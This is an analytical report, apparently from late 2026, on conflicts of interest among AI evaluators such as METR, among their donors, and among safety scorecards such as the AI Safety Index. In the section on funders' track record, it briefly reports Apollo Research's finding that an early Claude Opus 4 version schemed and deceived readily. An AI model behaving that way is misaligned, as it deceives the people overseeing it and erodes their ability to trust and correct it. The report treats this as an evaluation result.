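METR undertakes to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's full policy for deciding whether a tie matters. METR's staff write down the details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it.

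This turns the accountants' idea of independence in appearance into a procedure. Its main strength is that it has no list of forbidden ties, so an unusual tie can't slip through by being left off. It also considers each person's role in the assessment, so a former Anthropic employee who set up the test computers raises less concern than one who wrote the conclusions.

The weakness is that METR has to guess how an outsider would see a conflict. Its staff work in a small field where former employees of developers are ordinary colleagues, so they may find a past job at a developer less suspicious than a stranger would. METR's commitment also lets it omit a conflict that it believes it has mitigated, and readers can't judge the mitigation if they don't know about the conflict.

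Bak-Coleman applied the test to the whole field and doubted that the field would pass. He asked how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. He also traced people moving between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, the charities that fund them and the developers. Page Hedley, who runs Forum member Guidelight, was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which runs one of METR's pooled funds. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

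None of this shows that anyone slanted a result. Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that former employees had sold their shares or changed their minds, and said he was concerned about the structure and how the public sees it, not anyone's intentions. Selling shares removes one financial interest but leaves friendships and hopes of future work in place.

When staff move between evaluators, second opinions become less independent. METR's website now lists Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the Hugging Face team, among its technical staff.

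### What AEF-1 bars and what it leaves to disclosure

People involved in the Forum's work responded to the November post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist of specific questions for evaluators. His second post criticised it in detail.

AEF-1 prohibits the developer under test from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. For most other ties, it relies on disclosure, requiring evaluators to clearly state potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

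Bak-Coleman objected above all to the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting job there last week or has an offer from it can truthfully answer no. He compared this with the American scientific journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. He also compared AEF-1's treatment of rival companies with the rules two American heart associations set for the panels that write their medical guidelines. For family, a comparison is the *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* of ETR, a health organisation, which applies the US rules for federally funded health research.

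| Tie | Under AEF-1 | Under other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting | No specific question | PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Family | Direct shareholdings of a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant | ETR's staff must disclose financial interests of a spouse, partner or dependent child, including consulting fees as well as shares |
| A rival company's stake in the assessor | Disclosure | The heart associations let a panel member with ties to a rival company discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |

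To show how much the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman invented a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is testing the company, his sister offers him a job there. He wants the job and wants the company to invite him back, so he writes a favourable report. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

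The example is a fair criticism of the checklist but less fair to AEF-1 as a whole. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would cover the job offer, and an honest evaluator who took that duty seriously would report it. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. A dishonest evaluator could also defend his silence by saying that he had answered every question correctly, which would be harder if the form asked about job offers.

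AEF-1's treatment of family is closer to normal practice than his example suggests, since ETR's definition would also exclude a sister's shares. The two differ more in the type of interest they count. ETR's policy includes a husband's consulting fees from the developer, while AEF-1's clause on relatives concerns shares they own directly.

Bak-Coleman also complained that AEF-1 ignores the long literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a policy about a page long, which suggests the Forum could have borrowed a rule on recent interests instead of writing a weaker one. He also complained about donors, whose stakes in AI companies can stay undisclosed under AEF-1.

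### Three evaluators with ties to the developer

Bak-Coleman named three cases in which he thought a stricter rule would have required disclosure or recusal, meaning that the person steps aside.

In the case of the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job, METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. That was literally correct, so the checklist did not reveal the conflict. However, METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's evidence for them. Readers could therefore learn of the conflict, which is the purpose of AEF-1's general duty and METR's own policy.

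Disclosure was a limited remedy here, however, because METR's team was small enough for one person's view to strongly influence the findings, and readers could not examine most of the key evidence to see whether it had. It is also hard to say which way the job talks would bias the results. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast might please investors but alarm others. METR also criticised Anthropic's risk report on the same day, which is some evidence against leniency.

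Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. The two subjects differ, so he was not checking his own work on persuasion. But he was judging a model made by a company that had paid him, and a reader would reasonably want to know that.

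Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, whose website lists him as a member of technical staff. The post that Bak-Coleman cites for the move dates from September 2025, about five months before METR began its pilot with OpenAI and three other developers. METR's report on the pilot credits Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of his OpenAI job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. This is the clearest of the three gaps. A 48-month rule like PNAS's would easily cover that job.

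In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum cited Transluce's mental health evaluation and METR's report on the pilot as early examples of AEF-1's adoption.

### Goodfire and a rival's stake

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four assessors. Bak-Coleman used this to show that AEF-1 bans control of an evaluator only by the developer being tested. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking that clause. The evaluator would only have to disclose any shares the rival held in it.

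Public announcements establish Anthropic's investment in Goodfire and the agreement with OpenAI, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them in any evaluation under AEF-1.

The Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1 here because its bar on ownership or governance covers every frontier developer, including rivals of the one being assessed. It is less clear whether the bar covers small shareholdings.

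OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, it would also make money from that sale, so both Goodfire and Anthropic would have a reason to keep OpenAI interested, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can check its findings, so OpenAI may worry less about a slanted result than about a leak of OpenAI's methods to a competitor.

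OpenAI can protect itself against that risk by screening assessors' staff for conflicts of interest, as its agreement with Transluce allows. But a developer that screens its assessors has strong reason to look for ties to its rivals and little reason to object to friendly ties to itself, which worry the public more.

### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest one for the Forum to address by amending AEF-1. Disclosing that an evaluator hopes to be invited back would add little, because every report would contain the same disclosure, so it wouldn't help readers tell evaluators apart. Recusal can't help either, because it would exclude every evaluator.

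The Forum's letter does more on this point than AEF-1. Besides protection from retaliation, its signatories want funding that would continue after unflattering conclusions. Treating the dropping of an evaluator as retaliation would address the problem directly. But a developer can nearly always find another reason not to renew an agreement, so the protection would be hard to enforce unless the agreement had a minimum term fixed in advance or someone else chose the evaluator.

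### Would stricter rules cost competence?

The best argument against strict rules is that they would disqualify the people most able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that experts will probably have had some contact with the companies. This is especially likely for experts on the newest systems, which few outsiders have worked on. There is also no established method yet that a careful newcomer could follow. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

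Staff numbers are also small. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and METR has six researchers at Anthropic and another assessment to run at OpenAI. A 48-month exclusion counted back from December 2026 would reach almost to the release of ChatGPT, so it would bar nearly everyone who had worked at a developer on later models. If ties to a competitor also counted, a former OpenAI employee could not assess Anthropic or Google either, and an evaluator could hardly use her.

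PNAS's 48-month rule only determines which interests count as relevant. Authors with a recent tie can still publish if they disclose it. The expertise argument is therefore a good reason not to exclude former employees, but it doesn't justify leaving their old jobs off a checklist. METR could add a question about past employment in one sentence without losing Cunningham.

Universities make a similar distinction when choosing reviewers for research proposals. The University of Waterloo's *Conflict of interest guidelines for applications undergoing merit or ethical review* acknowledge that people with a perceived conflict can sometimes bring valuable expertise, and that a conflict can exist even if nothing improper results.

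The heart associations' rule would suit many evaluators better than disclosure alone or exclusion. A former OpenAI employee could explain how the company's training systems work and help design the tests, and colleagues without that history could decide what the results mean. METR's test already requires staff to record who contributed what, so METR could apply such a rule with little extra paperwork. The rule would be harder to apply at an organisation as small as Apollo Research, where the person with the conflict may be the only one with the knowledge to write the conclusion.

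The rule on job talks with the developer should be stricter than the rule on past jobs, because staff can choose whether to hold talks during an assessment but cannot undo a past job. An evaluator could require staff to report an approach from the developer at once and to leave the project if they want to pursue it. The evaluator would then lose one person for one assessment. A cooling-off period, which would stop staff from joining the developer for a year or so afterwards, would do more to remove the incentive to please the developer, but every recruit would have to accept it, and METR already struggles to hire.

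## Philanthropic funders' financial and personal ties to AI developers

A cooling-off period would restrict an evaluator's staff but not its donors. Several people who built AI safety philanthropy have invested in frontier developers, gone to work for them or married people at these companies. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may therefore still be funded by that developer's shareholders.

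### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, give their money away through their foundation, Good Ventures. It follows the recommendations of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving recommended both early grants to Apollo Research. Good Ventures also gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017, according to Newsio. The money was a donation, so the couple received no shares in return.

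Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors when it announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. According to a New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he served as a nonvoting board observer. In early 2025 he and his wife transferred their shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

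Apollo received its two grants in 2023 and 2024, while the couple still owned the shares themselves, and by December 2024 it was publishing tests of Anthropic's models. Apollo therefore relied for its early funding on people who personally held shares in a company it tested.

The transfer ended that, but the nonprofit's identity still matters, because evaluators' budgets may rise and fall with Anthropic's share price if the nonprofit pays for AI evaluation. The tie is much looser if it funds something unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

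### Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He took the seat as part of the $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy's public account of that grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The disclosure was unusually frank, but Karnofsky still joined the board rather than recusing himself.

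The Amodeis left OpenAI and started Anthropic, where Daniela is now president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, later wrote on his blog that through her he had a financial interest in both companies. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies. By the time of Anthropic's November 2026 listing, each of its seven co-founders held shares worth more than $20 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, a copy of an NPR story.

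Karnofsky no longer chooses grants, but some of his former colleagues still do, and the people they fund may have to judge safety policies he helped write. Under the accountants' code, this would be a familiarity threat.

Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who wrote about the risk of AI systems seeking power, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the documents that set out how its models should behave. In a public discussion, another researcher asked why he was comfortable accepting shares when he might one day have to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict but said he would accept the shares for now, partly because he could give the money away and partly for his own freedom and family. He said he might give them up if his role changed. He added that refusing shares would not remove every bias, because an employee on a cash salary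 may still avoid annoying people for fear of losing that salary.

Foundation staff who know that an AI developer may hire them for several times their salary have a reason to stay on good terms with it. AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment concerns people working on the evaluation, so it would not cover foundation staff.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He also supplies most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes to AI safety groups, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades Anthropic in its AI Safety Index. At the listing price, even a 0.1% stake in Anthropic would be worth more than $1 billion.

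Anthropic received the best overall grade in the December 2024 and July 2025 editions of the index. Financial bias could explain this, since Tallinn, a founder of the institute that publishes the index, has invested in Anthropic. But an honest panel would also give Anthropic the best grade if it were the least careless company. The financial explanation is fairly weak because outside experts assign the grades, and the institute has not needed Tallinn's money to keep going since Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021.

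### What Anthropic's stock market listing changed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The shares closed at $97.17 that day. By 26 November they were just below $83, according to Bourgi in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*.

Before the listing, a donor's stake in Anthropic was hard to sell and its value was an estimate. Donors will now be able to end the conflict of interest by selling their shares, though most cannot sell yet. Most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone holding more than 0.5% agreed not to sell for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 0.5% holding was worth roughly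 $5.5 billion at the offer price. If the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake owns more than 0.5%, it may have to keep most of its shares until November 2027.

The listing also created new donors on a scale unprecedented in AI safety. The table also includes the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, because its wealth likewise depends on a developer's value.

| Charitable pool | Approximate value | Who controls it | When the money can move |
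|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic, which owns the fund outright | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at about $95 a share | The employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Anthropic pays | After the employees' gifts |
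| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | The co-founders, who can withdraw it | Mostly by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation's holding of about 26% of OpenAI | $220 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation | The foundation's board | As the board decides |

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation's stake comes from a newsletter, AI Coachella Valley (2026), and later share issues may have changed it. In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience. An evaluator of OpenAI that accepted some of this money would be taking it from OpenAI's controlling shareholder.

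The co-founders' pledge is the least certain. Anthropic described the pledges in its listing filing as voluntary, revocable statements of intent, and the co-founders have not decided on recipients. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price. At the offer price less than four weeks later, the same pledge was worth about $32 billion more. The seven co-founders also sold $1.96 billion of shares in the offering, about 1.4% of their holdings, and received the proceeds personally.

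Employees' pledges are closer to reaching charities. About half of the staff take part in Anthropic's donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treated the match as a cost to other investors. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some may then leave the money for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum yearly payout.

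If the match goes to the charity the employee picks, three-quarters of a longer-serving employee's matched gift comes from Anthropic. An evaluator that refuses fees from Anthropic would have little reason to regard that money as independent. METR's rule against donations that developers' employees make or direct should cover it. But the rule is harder to apply to money from a pooled fund, unless the fund's managers tell METR who contributed. It also does not clearly cover gifts from former employees who kept their shares.

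Evaluators would find these amounts hard to ignore. If they received 0.1% of the combined $76 billion in employee and matching funds, that would be $76 million, more than the $71 million METR said it had raised in six months.

### How a donor's shares could affect an assessment

If a foundation holds $5 billion of one developer's shares and sells them to fund its grants, a safety finding that lowers the share price by 2% reduces the value of its holding by $100 million. That is more than six times the funding METR asked for in 2026. The foundation's staff can calculate this loss, although many would never think to do so.

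Philanthropic funders' influence begins with the choice of projects. A funder might have money for only one of two good proposals, one to test every company's models for knowledge of biological weapons and the other to examine whether a particular developer breaks its own safety framework. If some of the experts the funder consults have worked with that developer, the first proposal may come to seem more constructive, and the second may go unfunded without anyone suppressing it.

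Applicants notice which proposals win and write the next ones accordingly. Grantees also think about renewal, so future grants enter the condition for honest reporting just as future contracts do. If an evaluator expects another $6 million from the foundation, and suppressing a finding would still cost it $500,000 on average, as in the earlier example, then honest reporting costs more than suppression only if a harsh report has more than about an 8% chance of losing all the grants.

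A developer that dislikes a report could easily exceed 8%, but a donor who has many other interests and has publicly told the developer to slow down probably would not. A donor's stake is therefore a weaker pressure than a developer's contract, but it reaches evaluators that have refused contracts, and it can reach several at once if they share a donor.

The direction of the bias is also not obvious. Somebody who invested in Anthropic because it promised to be careful may want the public to worry about AI but also to think that Anthropic handles it better than its rivals. A grantee could serve both aims by reporting alarming things about the technology while going easy on Anthropic in comparisons between companies. Alarming reports from grantees therefore don't rule out bias. Ruling it out would require comparing how the same evaluator treats Anthropic and a competitor under similar conditions.

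Omissions are the hardest to find. An evaluator could report accurately on every model it tests but never ask whether a publicly traded company with more than $100 billion promised to charity has changed how it sets its safety thresholds.

### The record so far

Recipients of this money have criticised Anthropic, sometimes severely. In 2025 Apollo Research, which had received grants from Good Ventures, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Anthropic did not release that version, so the advice was easy to follow, but an evaluator trying to please Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to have given it.

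In late 2025, Tallinn's fund offered to match up to $1.6 million in donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of AI more capable than humans. Such a halt would destroy much of the value of Tallinn's investment. It seems more likely that his shares had little effect on the offer than that he thought a halt too unlikely to matter.

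METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whom Anthropic named as an investor in its 2021 round. Individuals from the trading firm Jane Street also donate, and Anthropic's prospectus includes Jane Street among its customer case studies, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Yet on 5 November, 13 days before Anthropic priced its shares, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) later presented METR's findings as support for a former Anthropic researcher who had accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

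These cases are evidence against the simplest worry, that donors with ties to AI developers buy silence. They provide much less evidence about how funders choose what to support, because foundations publish the grants they make but seldom the proposals they reject. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can count the proposals to investigate Anthropic that it rejected, or compare them with proposals to investigate OpenAI.

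Recusal would help with staff. A grant-maker whose wife runs a developer can leave the room when colleagues discuss a group that assesses it, and the foundation can publish the recusal. The University of Waterloo's guidelines raise much the same question for reviewers, and the heart associations' distinction between advising and voting would also work for grants. But recusal would not work in the same way for the donor. Even if Moskovitz handed every decision on AI evaluation to other people, the money would still be his, and his grant-makers would know where it came from.

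### Does giving the shares to charity remove the conflict?

Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, billionaires, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's members. He described a simple pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked whether merely putting a charity in the middle removes the influence, and compared the arrangement with tobacco and pharmaceutical funding. He made the map with extensive help from AI, called it far from exhaustive and invited corrections.

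The tobacco comparison fits some of these donors much better than others. In 2017 Philip Morris promised about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and the World Health Organization told governments not to work with the foundation. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, Anthropic's match and the OpenAI Foundation resemble that arrangement, in which the company itself was paying. The comparison fits Moskovitz and Tuna less well, because they do not run Anthropic and Moskovitz has publicly asked the company to slow down.

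Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and no longer gain personally. That reply is stronger than he allows, because someone who can't spend the proceeds on themselves has lost the most obvious motive for protecting a share price. The couple also gave up billions of dollars to make the move. The reply does not apply to Anthropic's co-founders, who have sold shares for themselves and can withdraw their pledges.

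But the reply also depends on the assumption that personal gain was the main motive. Moskovitz had a fortune of more than $12 billion from other sources and promised in 2010 to give most of it away. Another billion would have changed his own life very little, but it could pay for more of the work he cares about, and it still can from inside a nonprofit.

An Anthropic employee made the point more sharply in the discussion of Carlsmith's shares, while arguing that shares did not much affect the employee's own judgement. The employee had pledged half of their shares to charity, and reasoned that giving them up would remove little of the charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues with far larger holdings would support similar causes. This implies that evaluators can have the same incentive without owning shares, in which case no rule about personal finances would cover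 it. An evaluator who believes that Anthropic's wealth will soon pay for her whole field, and for causes she thinks matter more than her job, has a reason to hope that the share price holds up. TechCrunch valued the company's fund, the pledges and the match at $156 billion in total, at about $95 a share, so each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion.

Charities that hold shares in an AI developer are not necessarily independent shareholders, either. In the documents Anthropic filed for its listing, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of charities holding the company's shares. The proxies change little in practice, because the co-founders already control 50.1% of the vote, but they remove one way the charities could have pressed the company on safety.

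On balance, Bak-Coleman is right that the conflict of interest remains after the transfer and harms the appearance of independence. But the conflict is weaker than before, and he gives no example of a finding that it changed.

### Funders without a large stake

The other reply is that no funder of similar size exists without ties to AI developers. According to Jacobine's extract from the New York Times, Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. Evaluators that refused his money and Tallinn's would lose two of the donors who understood the subject earliest.

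Some philanthropic money has no ties to AI developers. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation both support METR. Pew's money came from oil, and Packard's from a computer company that does not build frontier models. Buterin's came from cryptocurrency. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Packard, Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people. That is $100 million a year, enough to fund several organisations of METR's size, but the foundations intend it for many subjects, including education, jobs and culture. Governments can also pay, but they have their own interest in whether their AI companies succeed. Few donors have no stake in AI companies' success and also specialise in testing frontier models.

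It is also getting harder to say which donors have a financial tie to a developer. MacKenzie Scott, one of the Audacious Project's backers, got her fortune from Amazon, whose holding in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The Gates Foundation's money first came from Microsoft, which bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic could also become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index around 10 December, after 15 days of trading, so any foundation with an index fund may soon own a little of it. Treating all of these ties as conflicts would leave evaluators with almost no donors and give readers no useful information. A sensible rule would need a threshold, such as shares in one developer exceeding 5% of a donor's assets.

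The scarcity of untied donors is a good reason to take tied money, but not to keep the tie quiet. In a December 2026 post, Bak-Coleman complained that AEF-1 allows donors' stakes in AI companies to stay undisclosed. The Forum's September letter leaves a similar gap, because it bars ownership and business ties with developers but not with their shareholders. An evaluator that took AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts seriously might still name a donor's stake, but only if it knew about the stake. If a spokesman will not tell the New York Times which nonprofit holds the shares, a grantee filling in a checklist may not know either.

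So the duty would have to begin with the donors. METR already has to find out whether a gift comes from a developer's employee before it can refuse it. It could also ask every foundation and pooled fund how much of their money depends on the value of a company METR tests, and publish the answers next to its findings.

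## Scorecards that grade developers from public evidence

Scorecard publishers have donors too, but because they work mainly from public documents, a developer cannot deny them access, cut their time short or redact their conclusions. When the French developer Mistral did not answer a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute in 2026, the institute graded the company anyway and placed it last. However, scorecards cannot cover unpublished information.

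### How a scorecard is made

A publisher chooses criteria, gathers evidence on each company, grades that evidence, decides how much each grade counts, and publishes the result. Any of the first four steps can change how the companies rank.

Weights are the easiest to overlook. In an invented example, one company scores 80 for disclosure and 40 for testing, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first company leads by 60 to 55. If the publisher counts testing double, the second leads by 57 to 53, although neither company has changed what it does.

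### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition. It was still the edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that companies and outsiders have run on current models.
- Current harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
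- Safety frameworks (4) covers the content of each company's published policy.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying on safety laws.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and emailed each company 35 questions, which five companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and could decide how much weight to give each indicator.

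The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. A B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, and a company receives the highest letter its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
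| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
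| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The 2026 questionnaire also asked companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. The institute concluded that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. One reason it gave was that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model.

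### SaferAI, Stanford and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work there, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They measure what a company commits to on paper, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in 2024 that the ratings were there "to fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments.

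Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 items they disclosed, such as the sources of their training data or the energy a training run used. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The researchers then sent each company its scores and discussed them with the company. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points during this stage. The discussions may have corrected real errors, but they may also have favored companies with more staff available to contest their scores.

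The team disclosed two ties to companies it graded. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team said it had finalised the scores before then, he took no further part and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Combining disclosure with recusal was good practice, though the note omits when his talks with Google began. The team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to search for information about six companies, including Anthropic, and checked everything the agent found by hand.

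AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses how AI companies work to avert catastrophic risks. The site appears dormant, since it was last updated in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of companies' safety research but had to add newer work itself.

| Scorecard | What it grades | How it scores | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|
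| AI Safety Index | Broad safety conduct | Experts' letter grades, with equal weight for six domains | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Published safety frameworks | Percentages with fixed weights | July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | One point for each of 100 items | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Work to avert catastrophic risks | One researcher's assessment | September 2025 |

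Stanford's index still looks active, because its three editions came out at irregular intervals, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

These scorecards are only partly independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators and much of the evidence for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, and its own reviewers do only the grading. If both scorecards praise the same framework, the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

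### Why Meta's rank changes

In July 2025 SaferAI placed Meta third, with 22%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) placed Meta fifth of seven companies, scoring 1.06 against Google DeepMind's 1.76.

Much of the difference comes from SaferAI's weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) set out SaferAI's criteria, weights and scores for five companies. Meta scored highest in both areas, with 33% in the first and 36% in the second, and each area makes up a quarter of the total.

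One criterion asked whether a company had stated, at least in words, how much risk it would tolerate. Meta scored 90% and Google DeepMind 10%. The criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total, so the 80-point gap was worth about 1.9 points, nearly all of Meta's two-point lead. Meta's clearer sentence about risk tolerance is a real merit in its framework, but a small basis for ranking it above Google DeepMind.

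Frameworks were only one of six domains in the AI Safety Index, so Meta's relatively good framework could not raise its overall grade much. Meta received a D for risk assessment and a D+ for current harms, compared with a C- and a C+ for Google DeepMind.

Stanford's index ranks the companies differently again. Among the six it has scored in every edition, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025. Companies that let anyone download their models did well in 2023, often because they also disclosed more about the data and computing power behind them. In 2025 Meta still earned 75% of the points for information about the model itself, while Google and OpenAI earned none. But Meta earned no points for describing its safeguards, while OpenAI earned 80%. A researcher studying how a model works could reasonably prefer a different company from an official worried about misuse.

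A company's rank can also move when its conduct has barely changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) placed Meta sixth of eight companies in December, with 1.10 points. In July 2026 Meta came fourth of nine, with 1.32. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below 1.10.

### Judgement, disclosure and silence

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer's opinion can affect a company's overall grade. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade there by a full letter, the company's overall score goes up by about 0.02. OpenAI, which fell from a C+ to a C in 2026, was 0.02 points short of keeping its old grade.

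Averages can also hide a single grave problem. Krishan (2026) pointed out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, was also the one the reviewers criticised for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so a reviewer who weighted the nine equally would give it less than 2% of the overall grade.

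Stanford's yes-or-no items leave less room for opinion, but they give companies credit for disclosing information even when it is unfavorable. IBM earned 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. The score reflects IBM's openness about how it builds its models, not whether the models are safe. A company can even earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids it to disclose something.

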